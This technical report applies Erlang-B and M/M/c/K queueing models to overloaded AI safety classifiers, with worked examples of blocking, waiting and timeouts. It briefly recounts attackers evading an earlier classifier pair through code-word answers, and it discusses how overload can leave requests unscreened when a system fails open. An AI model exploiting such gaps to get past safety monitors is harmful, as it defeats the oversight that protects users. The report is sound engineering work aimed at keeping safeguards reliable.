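# Blocking, queueing and overloaded AI safety classifiers: what the Erlang-B and M/M/c/K models show

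## What is a safety classifier, and what does it mean for one to be overloaded?

A safety classifier is a model or program that checks whether a piece of content breaks a safety policy. The content may be a prompt that a user typed, a response that a language model wrote, or an action that an AI agent is about to take, such as deleting a file. The classifier returns a verdict, and other software acts on it. Many classifiers are themselves language models, and engineers often call them guardrail models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by a firm that tests AI systems, describes the check as adding delay and expense to every request without adding a feature that the user asked for.

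A classifier also needs hardware, which limits how many checks it can run at once. If requests come in faster than the classifier can finish them, it can't check them all right away. Telephone engineers met this problem more than a century ago, when Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer at the Copenhagen telephone exchange, began to model mathematically how an exchange handles calls that arrive at random. The Erlang-B formula gives the share of calls that arrive when every line is busy. A more general model, M/M/c/K, also covers callers who can wait. In theory, both apply equally well to a classifier.

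### Where the check sits

An operator can place a classifier before the main model, after it, or around an agent's actions. An input check reads the prompt, and if it catches an attempted misuse, the operator doesn't have to run the main model. An output check reads the response. It can catch cases that the input check misses, especially where, as Artificial Analysis notes, an innocent-looking request produces a harmful answer. However, the service may have to hold back generated text until the output check finishes. Some products check only the prompt or only the response, and some classifiers score both together in a single call.

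One classifier can also cover both positions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, moved from separate input and output classifiers to one that reads the whole exchange. The older output classifier read the response as it streamed out. Attackers got past the older pair by having the model write answers in code words that looked harmless without the prompt. The newer classifier first reads the prompt alone, then reads the response in batches of tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces) together with the prompt. This check lasts as long as the response, so it puts a rather different load on the hardware from a single quick check of the prompt.

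Agents add a third position for a classifier. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by running commands, editing files or calling other services. Its actions often matter more than any text the user sees. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's coding agent now sends tool calls through a classifier instead of asking the user to approve each one. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. Anthropic also checks for hidden instructions in the web pages, files and command output that the agent reads.

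*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed architecture for governing agents, divides controls more finely, placing them at four points: a gate before the action, a monitor during it, an audit after it, and a route for escalating to a person. Rules that must never be broken should be checked before or during the action, while softer limits, such as a spending budget, can wait for the audit. A control's position therefore determines how much harm a late verdict can do, because a gate can still stop an action that an audit can only report.

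A classifier's position also affects how much work reaches it. In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that gives the final answer, but tool checks run every time the tool they guard is called. If one user instruction sets off forty tool calls and each needs a check, the classifier receives forty requests. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, splits long prompts and responses into chunks and checks each one separately. In discussions of load, "request" therefore means one item that reaches the classifier, not one message from a user.

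### Checks that hold the request and checks that run alongside

Some checks must finish before the main model starts, while others start at the same time and interrupt the model if they find a problem. *Guardrails*, OpenAI's documentation for its agent software, describes both modes for input checks. The parallel mode is the default and keeps the delay small, but the model may have used tokens or run tools before the check finds a problem. OpenAI recommends finishing the check first where starting the main agent is too expensive or risky, and running it in parallel where speed matters more than wasted work.

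OpenAI calls the holding mode "blocking" execution. This report uses "holding" because "blocking" has a different meaning in queueing theory, as explained below.

When the classifier falls behind, a holding check makes the user or agent wait for the whole backlog. With a parallel check, a short backlog may cause no noticeable delay. If the main model needs a second to produce its first words, a verdict that arrives after 300 ms is still in time. With a longer backlog, the answer is finished or a tool has already run before the verdict arrives. Running checks in parallel doesn't reduce the classifier's workload, because each check occupies it for just as long in either mode.

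### Slots, load and waiting room

A slot is the capacity to run one check at a time. Queueing theorists call it a server, which could be mistaken here for a computer, and write the number of slots as c. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of requests that reach the classifier per second. The service rate, μ, is the number of checks one slot completes per second while busy. If a check takes a tenth of a second on average, μ is 10.

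Offered load combines the two rates:

a = λ/μ

The offered load equals the arrival rate times the mean check time. Its unit is the erlang, and one erlang is enough work to keep one slot busy all the time. In *Teletraffic theory / Traffic*, a set of university lecture notes, Virtamo gives the example of a local telephone switch that receives 1,800 calls an hour, each lasting three minutes on average. The offered load is 1,800 × 3/60 = 90 erlangs, so if there were enough lines for every call, about 90 would be busy at a typical moment. Virtamo calls offered traffic a theoretical concept because it describes what the system would carry if it had no limits. A real switch carries less traffic whenever some callers fail to get through.

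Utilisation is the offered load divided by the number of slots:

ρ = a/c

The slots can keep up on average when utilization is below 1, but above 1 the work exceeds capacity, and some of it must go undone or pile up. Textbooks define utilization in different ways. Iversen (2015), a standard text on telephone traffic, uses the term for the traffic that each line actually carries, which can never exceed 1. Utilization as defined above can exceed 1 because it counts all the work that arrives, including what the classifier never gets to.

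A request is blocked when it arrives while all of the classifier's slots and waiting places are full, so it never enters the classifier. This is different from a policy refusing the content. A blocked request may be harmless, but the classifier has not checked it.

The waiting room is the number of requests that may wait for a slot. If the system can hold K requests in total, including c in slots, the waiting room is K − c. If it is zero, every request that arrives when the slots are full is blocked. A very large waiting room means that hardly any requests are blocked, but some wait a long time.

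The old telephone exchange that Iversen describes used both blocking and queueing. Each conversation occupied a line for two or three minutes, and a caller who found no free line heard a busy tone and could not wait for one. The equipment that set up the calls was busy for only a tenth of a second to a second per call. Calls queued for it, usually too briefly for callers to notice. A safety check is closer in length to call setup than to a conversation, even when the formula used to model it comes from the conversation lines.

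### Ten slots, 100 milliseconds

This report uses the same example throughout. A classifier has 10 slots, and a check takes 100 ms on average. Each slot completes 10 checks a second, so the classifier can complete at most 100 a second. It first receives 80 requests a second, then 120.

| Quantity | Symbol | Normal traffic | Heavy traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slots | c | 10 | 10 |
| Service rate per slot | μ | 10 per second | 10 per second |
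| Arrival rate | λ | 80 per second | 120 per second |
| Offered load | a | 8 erlangs | 12 erlangs |
| Utilisation | ρ | 0.8 | 1.2 |

In heavy traffic, if 120 requests arrive every second and the classifier can finish 100, at least 20 a second, or one in six, go without a completed check for as long as the traffic lasts. In normal traffic the classifier has spare capacity on average, but requests arrive unevenly. With no queue, the Erlang-B formula predicts that about 12% of them will arrive when all ten slots are busy.

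A check time of 100 ms is a plausible round number, but real check times vary widely. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a July 2026 engineering blog post on tianpan.co, gives 15 to 40 ms for a light jailbreak detector and under 90 ms for a dedicated moderation classifier. Cloudflare reports about 500 ms for Llama Guard 3 8B, an open classifier with eight billion parameters. At that speed, the same ten slots would complete only 20 checks a second, and the "normal" 80 requests a second would be an offered load of 40 erlangs, four times what the classifier can handle. Artificial Analysis's published timings exclude any wait for a slot because it tested models with one request in flight at a time, which is the right way to measure a check.

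### A peak, an overload and an outage

Engineers use "overloaded" loosely, and the word covers at least three situations that call for different remedies.

A random peak occurs when requests happen to arrive close together. At 80 requests a second the example classifier has enough slots, but fifteen requests may arrive within a few hundredths of a second, leaving five without a slot. Arrivals then slow and slots come free, so even a small waiting room would have held those five until they could be checked. If requests came at regular intervals and every check took the same time, these peaks would not occur. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, Google's chapter on running large services, points out that there would then be no reason to queue requests while capacity was sufficient.

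Under sustained overload, requests arrive on average faster than the classifier can process them. At 120 requests a second, the backlog grows by 20 every second, so a queue with 100 places fills in about five seconds and stays full. After that, each request that gets in waits about a second, and the classifier still turns away about 20 requests a second because the queue adds no capacity. A bigger queue only delays this by a few seconds. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues*, guidance for customers of Amazon's cloud service, recommends queues for absorbing spikes but warns against long backlogs, because servers then process requests whose senders have already given up.

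In an outage, the classifier returns no verdicts or loses a large share of its slots, even though requests may be arriving at a normal rate. The blog post at tianpan.co describes an outage in which the main model stays healthy all night, but every user request fails for forty minutes because the classifier in front of it has timed out. The Erlang formulas assume a fixed number of slots, so they cover random peaks and sustained overload but not outages.

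Losing capacity can cause a sustained overload, and an overload can cause a loss of capacity. If the example classifier loses three of its ten slots, it can complete only 70 checks a second, so 80 requests a second becomes a sustained overload even though users are behaving as before. Google describes the reverse case, a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. Cutting the traffic to 9,000 almost certainly won't rescue it, because the machines still running are too few to handle that load. If only a tenth of them are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 before the service can recover. It can be hard to tell from outside which problem a service has. When OpenAI's Moderation API, a hosted content classifier, returned more errors and slower answers than usual, the company added capacity and the service recovered. That fits an overload, but it also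 fits the loss of some machines, and OpenAI's incident notice doesn't include a cause.

### Passed, refused or delayed

An overflow request is one that the classifier could not take or could not finish in time. A system fails open if it lets the request proceed unscreened, and fails closed if it refuses the request. Vendors have built both. Anthropic's coding agent denies an action that comes back without a verdict, while Cloudflare lets a request proceed if the operator has set the relevant category only to flag content.

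Computer security has older versions of both terms. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, treats failing open as a design flaw, in which a product that meets an error falls back to a less secure state than necessary. One of its examples involves overload. A network switch normally sends each message only to the machine it is meant for, but when its address table overflows, the switch may start sending traffic to every machine, including an eavesdropper's. An attacker can cause the overflow on purpose. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the counterpart, *fail secure*, as a way of stopping that keeps the system in a secure state, though the failure might still damage some part of it.

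The claim to test is that loss models, in which a request that finds no room leaves the system, force the operator of an overloaded safety layer to choose between unscreened requests and delayed ones. With no waiting room, requests that arrive when all the slots are full go unchecked. Adding waiting room means fewer requests go unchecked, but more of them wait. It can therefore seem that the operator has only one control, which trades unscreened requests against delay.

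People sometimes phrase the first half of the claim as "dropping a request unscreened", which can mean two things. Either the classifier skips the request, which then goes to the main model unchecked, or the service discards the request, so the user gets an error and the model never receives it. Engineers who write about overload normally mean the second. When Google advises dropping traffic, it means turning requests away, for example with the standard web error for an unavailable service. The second meaning also matches the telephone models. In a teaching text from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, callers who find every line busy "immediately depart from the system" and count as lost.

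A request that can't enter the classifier is still in the service's software, unlike a blocked caller, who leaves the telephone exchange and has nowhere else to go. The formula gives the rate of blocked requests but doesn't cover what happens to them next. In the heavy-traffic example, the service could answer those 20 requests a second unchecked or return error messages.

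## What does the Erlang-B formula say?

The Erlang-B formula gives the share of requests blocked when none can wait, using only the offered load and the number of slots. Telephone companies used it to decide how many lines to install. It applies to a safety classifier if the operator doesn't let requests queue.

Erlang was a schoolteacher until he met Johan Jensen, the chief engineer of the Copenhagen Telephone Company, at meetings of the Danish Mathematical Association. The company hired him in 1908 to run a new laboratory. A year later, according to Heyde's *Erlang, Agner Krarup*, he showed that if calls start at random, the number of calls in any period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events. In 1917 he published a formula for the share of calls that an exchange with a limited number of lines would lose. MacTutor's biography, *Agner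 Krarup Erlang*, reports that telephone companies in many countries, including the British Post Office, soon used the formula. Erlang's proofs were very brief and sometimes missing, so two telephone theorists, A. E. Vaulot in France and T. C. Fry in the United States, studied Danish to read the originals.

### Four assumptions

The model behind the formula makes four assumptions, given here for a classifier:

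- Requests arrive at random at a steady average rate λ. The chance of an arrival in the next millisecond is always the same, whatever happened before. Mathematicians call this a Poisson process.
- The classifier has c identical slots. Each request needs one slot and can use any that is free.
- There is no waiting room.
- A request that arrives when all c slots are busy leaves and never returns.

The usual derivation also assumes that check times are exponentially distributed, so a check is equally likely to finish in the next millisecond however long it has already run. The formula holds without this assumption.

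Any request can use any free slot, so the software's choice among free slots doesn't affect the share of requests blocked. If the example classifier, with ten slots and 80 requests a second, always uses the lowest-numbered free slot, slot 1 is busy 89% of the time and slot 10 only 41%, but the classifier blocks the same share of requests as it would if it chose free slots at random.

Telephone engineers call the last assumption "blocked calls cleared". Iversen treats a blocked call as disappearing from the group of lines without after-effect, because another route may accept it. North American engineers long preferred a different assumption, "blocked calls held", in which a blocked caller keeps trying for as long as the call would have lasted and takes any line that comes free in that time. Iversen reports that this matched their measurements better, perhaps because blocked callers in the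 United States often tried again. With ten slots and 8 erlangs of traffic, 12% of requests arrive when the classifier is full under the first assumption, and 28% do under the second.

### From flows to the formula

Let p(n) be the share of time that exactly n slots are busy. The formula follows from comparing how often the number of busy slots rises with how often it falls.

Take the boundary between n − 1 and n busy slots. The number rises across it whenever a request arrives while n − 1 slots are busy, which happens λ·p(n − 1) times a second on average. It falls back when one of n busy slots finishes a check. Each busy slot finishes μ checks a second, so this happens n·μ·p(n) times a second. The number can't cross the boundary upwards twice without coming down in between, so in the long run the two rates must be equal:

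λ·p(n − 1) = n·μ·p(n)

Erlang called this kind of balance "statistical equilibrium", and he built most of his telephone work on it. Dividing both sides by n·μ, and writing a for λ/μ, gives

p(n) = (a/n)·p(n − 1)

Each share therefore follows from the one before. Starting with an idle classifier, p(1) = a·p(0), then p(2) = (a²/2)·p(0), then p(3) = (a³/6)·p(0), and in general

p(n) = (aⁿ/n!)·p(0)

where n! stands for n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Some number of slots from 0 to c is always busy, so the shares add up to 1, and this fixes p(0):

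p(0) = 1 / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^c/c!)

The share of time during which all c slots are busy is p(c), and this is the Erlang-B formula:

B(c, a) = (a^c/c!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^c/c!)

Technion's lecture notes *Erlang B/C/A in the QED Regime* (2002) rewrite the formula in a form that is easier to picture. If the classifier had unlimited slots, the number busy would follow a Poisson distribution with mean a. Erlang-B is the probability that this number equals c, divided by the probability that it is c or less. For ten slots and 8 erlangs, that is 9.9% divided by 81.6%, or 12.2%.

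The Erlang-B formula holds even when requests bring in more work than the slots can do. MIT's *Case 4*, from a textbook chapter on queues in city services such as emergency call centres, notes that λ/μ can be any size. The number of busy slots can't rise above c, so it always settles into a stable pattern.

### Working the example

Nobody computes B from the formula directly, because for a few hundred slots both a^c and c! are too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. Engineers add one slot at a time instead. Virtamo, in *Loss system*, gets the rule by dividing the formula for n slots by the formula for n − 1. The two sums differ only in their last term, so most of the expression cancels, leaving

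B(n) = a·B(n − 1) / (n + a·B(n − 1)), with B(0) = 1

With no slots every request is blocked, which is why B(0) is 1. For 80 requests a second, a is 8, and the first steps are:

B(1) = 8 × 1 / (1 + 8 × 1) = 0.889

B(2) = 8 × 0.889 / (2 + 8 × 0.889) = 0.780

B(3) = 8 × 0.780 / (3 + 8 × 0.780) = 0.675

Seven more steps give B(10) = 0.122. The same procedure with a = 12, for 120 requests a second, gives 0.302.

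| Slots | Blocked at 80 requests a second (8 erlangs) | Blocked at 120 requests a second (12 erlangs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| 4 | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| 6 | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 23.6% | 42.3% |
| 10 | 12.2% | 30.2% |
| 15 | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| 20 | 0.02% | 1.0% |

In normal traffic, the example classifier turns away about 9.7 of the 80 requests it receives each second, although it has a quarter more capacity than the average load requires. All of this blocking comes from uneven arrivals and check times.

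In heavy traffic it turns away about 36 of 120 requests, of which 20 exceed its capacity. The other 16 are lost because the slots aren't always busy, even in an overload. On average 8.4 of the ten are working. Sometimes there is a gap between requests, and without a queue, a slot that finishes during the gap sits idle until the next request arrives. A queue would recover most of those 16 requests, but it couldn't recover the 20 that exceed capacity.

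The periods when all ten slots are busy are also very short. The slots together finish 100 checks a second during these periods, so one becomes free after 10 ms on average. In normal traffic the classifier fills up about 12 times a second and stays full for about 10 ms each time, which again gives a total of 12% of the time. On average, less than one request arrives during each full period.

### Time and arrivals

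The derivation gives the share of *time* the classifier is full, but an operator wants to know the share of *requests* that arrive when it is full, and the two can be very different. Suppose one slot receives a request exactly every 100 ms and each check takes exactly 90 ms. The slot is busy 90% of the time, but no request arrives while it is busy. Bursts have the opposite effect. *How nearly do arriving customers see time-average behavior* describes a system that is usually empty, although most customers meet a long queue because they arrive in rare, heavy bursts.

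With Poisson arrivals the two shares are equal. Queueing theorists had long relied on this in particular models, and Wolff (1982) proved it in *Poisson Arrivals See Time Averages* under one main condition, that the arrivals after any moment are statistically independent of what the system has done up to that moment. The system may depend on past arrivals in any way.

The core of the proof divides time into very small intervals. In each one, the chance of an arrival is the same whether the classifier is full or has room, because arrivals in a Poisson process don't depend on earlier arrivals, and the classifier's state doesn't depend on later ones. So over any period, the expected number of requests that arrive while the classifier is full is λ times the expected time it spends full. In 100 seconds of normal traffic, the classifier is full for about 12.2 seconds, and about 973 of the 8,000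 requests (12.2%) arrive in those seconds. Wolff then shows that the actual long-run shares of requests and time agree, not just the expected values.

The condition can fail even when arrivals are Poisson. Wolff gives the example of two single-server queues in a row, where each customer takes exactly as long at the second as at the first. Arrivals at the second queue form a Poisson process, but the theorem fails there because the work already at that queue gives information about when the next customers will arrive. A safety classifier has a similar structure if it receives items from an earlier stage and long items are slow to process at both. The condition holds in Erlang's own model, where requests come from outside and check times are independent of everything else.

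### Why only the mean check time matters

The Erlang-B formula holds for any distribution of check times with the same mean, provided that arrivals are Poisson and the check times are independent of one another and of the arrivals. Queueing theorists call this property insensitivity. It is useful here because real check times are not exponentially distributed. A classifier takes longer to check a long document than a one-line prompt, and many checks of similar prompts take nearly the same time.

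Virtamo describes the general proof as non-trivial, but proves the case of a single slot in a few lines. The slot alternates between busy and idle periods. A busy period lasts one check, so its mean length is the mean check time, 1/μ. An idle period lasts until the next request, and since a Poisson process has no memory, its mean length is 1/λ regardless of how long the last check took. The share of time spent busy is therefore

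(1/μ) / (1/μ + 1/λ) = a / (1 + a)

which is exactly Erlang-B for one slot. The argument uses only the mean of the check time. If a single slot receives 8 requests a second and a check takes 100 ms on average, the busy periods average 100 ms and the idle ones 125 ms, so the slot is busy 44% of the time. It doesn't matter whether every check takes 100 ms or some take 10 ms and others a second.

Virtamo also gives a simple proof for unlimited slots, where the number of checks in progress has a Poisson distribution whose mean is λ times the mean check time. The proof for a finite number of slots greater than one needs more advanced mathematics. *Random Overlapping Intervals* (Oakes, 1976) covers a wider family of models, in which service times can have any distribution and the arrival rate can depend on how many servers are busy. Erlang's model is the case where the arrival rate stays constant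 until every server is busy and then drops to zero.

Because of insensitivity, an operator has to measure only the arrival rate and the mean check time to use the formula. A minority of long checks can still account for most of the load. Suppose 80% of the checks in the example take 20 ms and the other 20% take 420 ms. The mean is still 100 ms and blocking is still 12.2%, but the long checks account for 84% of the work. Halving their length would cut the mean to 58 ms, the offered load to 4.6 erlangs and blocking to about 1.2%.

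The load also rises when checks take longer. If users begin to send longer prompts and the mean check time grows from 100 to 150 ms, 80 requests a second amount to 12 erlangs. The classifier then blocks 30.2% of them, as it did in heavy traffic. The request rate hasn't changed, so an operator who watches only that rate would miss the cause.

### Pooling

Blocking depends on the number of slots as well as on utilisation. Ten slots at 80% utilisation block 12.2% of requests, but a hundred slots at the same utilisation block only about 0.4%. If those hundred slots receive 800 requests a second, they turn away about three a second. If an operator split them into ten separate groups of ten, each with a tenth of the traffic, the groups would turn away about 97 a second in total.

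The separate groups do worse because a request can reach a full group while another has free slots. Engineers took it for granted that merging groups helps, and many assumed this had been proved. Smith and Whitt (1981) pointed out in *Resource Sharing for Efficiency in Traffic Systems* that it had not, and gave two proofs. Their result assumes that the merged groups have the same service-time distribution, and they warn that merging groups with different distributions can make performance worse. This matters for safety classifiers because an operator might want to use the same hardware for quick prompt checks and for checks that last as long as a whole response.

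The effect is this large because random variation grows more slowly than traffic. With unlimited slots, the number busy would have mean a and standard deviation √a, so multiplying the traffic by ten multiplies the typical fluctuation by only about three. At 8 erlangs, ten slots leave two to spare, or 0.7 of a standard deviation. At 80 erlangs, a hundred slots leave twenty to spare, or 2.2 standard deviations, and the load rarely climbs that far.

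This suggests, as a rule of thumb, installing enough lines to match the offered load plus some multiple of its square root. The Technion notes cite a paper in which Erlang wrote that his company had long used this rule, "although without any absolute satisfactory statement of reasons". Virtamo's figures for 1% blocking show that larger loads need fewer lines per erlang. A load of 3 erlangs needs 8 lines, or 2.7 per erlang, while 100 erlangs need 117 lines and 1,000 erlangs need 1,029.

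However, a large group running close to its limit has little slack if the traffic forecast is wrong. Iversen compares groups that each have 1% blocking and then receive 20% more traffic. Blocking rises to 2.6% in a group of 10 lines and to 8.1% in a group of 100. The smaller group's lines were busy only 44% of the time before the increase, so it had more room for the extra calls.

Pooling removes most of the blocking caused by random peaks, but it can't make up for a sustained lack of capacity. At 120% utilisation, a group of a hundred slots blocks 19.6% of its requests, compared with 30.2% for a group of ten. However large the group, the share can't fall below 16.7%, because there is capacity for only five in every six requests.

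### What happens to a blocked request

In normal traffic, the example classifier blocks 9.7 requests a second. The formula applies whatever the surrounding software does with the blocked requests, as long as they aren't retried on the same slots, because retries would add to the arrival rate.

Telephone engineers had to decide separately where a blocked call could go, which affected how many lines they installed. Kai Moe, chief engineer at the Copenhagen company, argued against giving every group of lines the same blocking target. He compared the cost of one more line with the income from the extra calls it would carry. Each added line carries less than the one before, so at some point the next isn't worth its cost. In Denmark, according to Iversen, the next line had to carry at least 0.35 erlangs in primary groups but only 0.05 in groups with no alternative route.

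With 8 erlangs of traffic, the tenth line carries an additional 0.41 erlangs and the eleventh 0.32. The Danish rule would therefore stop at ten lines for a primary group and accept 12.2% blocking. For a group with no alternative route, it would continue to fifteen lines, with 0.9% blocking. For the same traffic, the engineers accepted more than ten times as much blocking when a blocked call could take another route.

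## What changes when requests can wait?

With a queue, a request that arrives when every slot is busy can wait until one is free. In normal traffic the example classifier is full for only about 10 ms at a time, so a short queue removes most of the 12% blocking and adds a few milliseconds of delay.

### The M/M/c/K model

The M/M/c/K model adds a waiting room to Erlang's loss model. Its name uses a notation that David George Kendall introduced in 1953, according to TU Berlin's *M/M/c, M/M/1/K, and Erlang Models*. The first M stands for random (Poisson) arrivals and the second for exponentially distributed check times. The number of slots is c, and K is the total number of requests the system can hold.

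While there are free slots, nothing changes from the loss model, and p(n) = (a/n)·p(n − 1) as before. Once all c slots are busy, the next request joins the queue. The classifier then finishes cμ checks a second, however many requests are waiting. Balancing rises against falls, as in the loss model, gives for each n from c + 1 to K

λ·p(n − 1) = cμ·p(n)

Dividing by cμ gives p(n) = ρ·p(n − 1). Each extra request in the queue multiplies the share of time by ρ, and so

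p(c + j) = ρ^j·p(c)

The shares must add up to 1, and the Erlang-B result B makes the sum short. B is the last term of 1 + a + … + a^c/c! divided by the whole sum, so the shares for 0 to c requests add up to p(c)/B. The shares for a queue of one or more add up to p(c) times ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(K − c). Setting the total to 1 gives

p(c) = B / (1 + B·(ρ + ρ² + … + ρ^(K − c)))

The classifier blocks a request only if it already holds K, and the share of requests that meet this state is

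P_K = p(c)·ρ^(K − c)

If K = c there is no waiting room, the sum in brackets is empty, and P_K is simply B.

For 80 requests a second and ten waiting places, B is 0.1217, ρ is 0.8 and the sum in brackets is 3.57. This gives

p(10) = 0.1217 / (1 + 0.1217 × 3.57) = 0.0848

P_K = 0.0848 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.0091

The classifier now blocks 0.9% of requests, or fewer than one a second, compared with 9.7 a second when none could wait.

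Textbooks differ in their terms and notation. Miller (2002), in *Formulas for Blocking Probability*, derives the same model but uses "blocking" for the share of requests that arrive when every slot is busy, including those that wait and then get a slot. By that definition, blocking in this example is 38.8%, although the classifier turns away only 0.9% of requests. Sztrik (2016), in *Basic Queueing Theory*, writes ρ for the offered load and a for utilisation, the reverse of the notation used here.

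### How long requests wait

Little's law gives the mean wait. It relates three averages for any queue that settles into a stable pattern: the mean number waiting equals the rate at which requests enter multiplied by the mean time they wait. With ten places and 80 requests a second, the mean queue length is

p(10)·(1 × ρ + 2 × ρ² + … + 10 × ρ¹⁰) = 1.15 requests

The classifier admits 79.3 requests a second, so the mean wait is 1.15/79.3 seconds, or 14.5 ms. This average includes the many requests that find a free slot and don't wait. The check takes another 100 ms.

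The same calculation for other waiting rooms gives the following figures, in which the mean wait covers only the requests that the classifier admits.

| Waiting places | Blocked at 80 a second | Mean wait at 80 a second | Blocked at 120 a second | Mean wait at 120 a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.2% | 0 | 30.2% | 0 |
| 5 | 3.0% | 8.1 ms | 20.3% | 26 ms |
| 10 | 0.9% | 14.5 ms | 18.0% | 64 ms |
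| 20 | 0.09% | 19.4 ms | 16.9% | 153 ms |
| 100 | almost none | 20.5 ms | 16.7% | about 950 ms |
| Unlimited | none | 20.5 ms | none, but the backlog keeps growing | keeps growing |

In normal traffic, adding ten waiting places cuts blocking to about a tenth of its previous level, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. The mean wait barely rises after the first twenty places, since the queue rarely gets that long. An operator can therefore remove nearly all blocking with an average delay of about a fifth of the time one check takes.

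In heavy traffic, the first ten waiting places recover most of the capacity the classifier lost to idle moments between requests, cutting blocking from 36 requests a second to about 22. The classifier is then busy almost all the time, so going from 10 places to 100 blocks only about 1.6 fewer requests a second and makes the accepted requests wait nearly a second.

Blocking and delay trade off most directly when requests arrive exactly as fast as the classifier can check them. At 100 requests a second, ρ is 1, every term in the bracketed sum is 1, and the blocked share becomes B/(1 + B·(K − c)). Without a queue, the classifier blocks 21.5% of requests. A queue with 100 places reduces this to about 1%, with a mean wait of half a second. Increasing the queue to 1,000 places cuts blocking another tenfold, to 0.1%, but also makes the mean wait ten times longer, at 5 seconds.

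### An unlimited queue and the Erlang-C formula

Suppose the waiting room has no limit and utilisation is below 1. The sum ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + … then comes to ρ/(1 − ρ), and no request is blocked. The quantity of interest is now the share of requests that must wait, which means all those that arrive when c or more are already in the system. Adding up p(c), ρ·p(c), ρ²·p(c) and so on gives p(c)/(1 − ρ), and substituting for p(c) gives the Erlang-C formula:

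C = B / (1 − ρ(1 − B))

For 80 requests a second,

C = 0.1217 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.8783) = 0.409

so 41% of requests wait. Erlang treated both cases himself. As the Technion notes record, his paper on the number of circuits covers loss and delay, and it applies the same square-root rule to each.

Adding a queue raises the share of requests that find all the slots full from 12% to 41%, because a waiting request takes a slot as soon as it is free. The classifier therefore stays full for 50 ms at a time on average instead of 10 ms, and eight slots are busy on average instead of seven. TU Berlin lists mixing up the two formulas as a common student mistake. A student who applies Erlang-B to a call centre with a hold queue gets a figure that is too low.

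The requests that do wait have a mean wait of 1/(cμ − λ), where cμ − λ is the spare capacity. Here that is 1/(100 − 80) seconds, or 50 ms. Averaged over all requests, the mean wait is

W = C/(cμ − λ) = 0.409/20 seconds = 20.5 ms

Waits are sensitive to small changes in traffic because the denominator is the spare capacity. At 95 requests a second, the spare capacity is only 5 a second, and the average wait among requests that have to queue is 200 ms.

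Pooling helps here as much as it did with blocking. With a hundred slots and 800 requests a second, only about 2% of requests have to wait, and those wait 5 ms on average. Sztrik gives a version of the square-root rule for this case. To keep the share of requests that wait to 10%, an operator needs about a + 1.42√a slots. For 8 erlangs this is just over 12, which rounds up to 13, the same as the exact formula gives.

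Erlang-B needs only the mean check time, but Erlang-C requires exponentially distributed check times. Waits are longer when check times vary more, because a few long checks can hold up many short ones. Sztrik gives an exact result for a single slot, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. If every check takes the same time, the mean wait is half what it would be with exponential check times. With the earlier mixture of 80% short checks (20 ms) and 20% long ones (420 ms), the mean wait is 78% longer than with exponential times.

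### The floor in a sustained overload

The blocked share in heavy traffic falls towards 16.7% and stops there. This doesn't depend on the details of the model. Over a long period, c slots can complete at most cμ checks a second on average. If λ requests arrive each second, the share that gets a check can't exceed cμ/λ, which is 1/ρ. So at least

1 − 1/ρ

of them can't get one from that capacity. In heavy traffic this is the one in six already seen.

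*Abandonment and Customers’ Patience in Tele-Queues* (Zeltyn, 2005) gives a relation for call centres that leads to the same lower bound. If a share L of callers leaves without service, agents are busy for a fraction ρ(1 − L) of the time. This fraction cannot exceed 1, so L is at least 1 − 1/ρ. The bound does not depend on when requests arrive, how many can wait or the order in which the classifier takes them.

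The 16.7% figure assumes that the checked requests are typical in length. A classifier that takes short requests first can check more requests in total. In the mixture above, with 120 requests a second, the 96 short ones need only 1.9 slots. The remaining 8.1 slots can handle about 19 of the 24 long ones, so only 4% of requests go unchecked. The undone work is still one sixth of the total, but all of it is now in the long requests. Reporting only the share of requests checked would make this look like a large improvement.

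The floor also applies to an unlimited queue, which never turns a request away. After ten minutes of heavy traffic, 72,000 requests have arrived. The classifier has checked about 60,000 of them, and the other 12,000, again one in six, are waiting. A request that arrives then waits about two minutes.

New requests then still have to wait after the overload ends. If traffic drops back to 80 a second, the classifier has only 20 checks a second to spare and needs another ten minutes to clear the backlog. With a limit of 100 waiting places, the classifier would have blocked about 12,000 requests during the overload, but no admitted request would have waited much more than a second, and the queue would have cleared about five seconds after traffic fell.

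A queue works much better for a short burst. If requests exceed capacity by λ − cμ a second, a waiting room of K − c places takes about (K − c)/(λ − cμ) seconds to fill. In heavy traffic, 100 places fill in about five seconds. If the burst ends sooner, the classifier can still check nearly every request, though late, and very few are turned away. Whether a queue gets more requests checked or only delays some of them therefore depends on how long the overload lasts, which neither formula predicts.

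### Timeouts

Software that calls a classifier usually sets a timeout, a limit on how long it will wait for an answer. An operator who has chosen a limit T needs to know what share of requests will exceed it.

Start with an unlimited queue that takes requests in order of arrival. A request that has to wait needs to see one check finish for each request ahead of it in the queue, plus one more. Because each queue length is ρ times as likely as the one before, every time a check finishes there is a chance of 1 − ρ that the freed slot goes to this request, however long it has already waited. Checks finish at a rate of cμ while the slots are full, so the request's turn comes at a rate of cμ(1 − ρ), which equals cμ − λ. The wait is therefore exponentially distributed, and

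P(wait > T) = C·e^(−(cμ − λ)T)

At 80 requests a second, the rate is 20 a second. The formula gives 0.409 × e⁻² = 5.5% for a limit of 100 ms, and 0.409 × e⁻⁵ = 0.3% for 250 ms. The order of service matters here because if the classifier took waiting requests at random, the mean wait would be the same but more requests would have very long waits.

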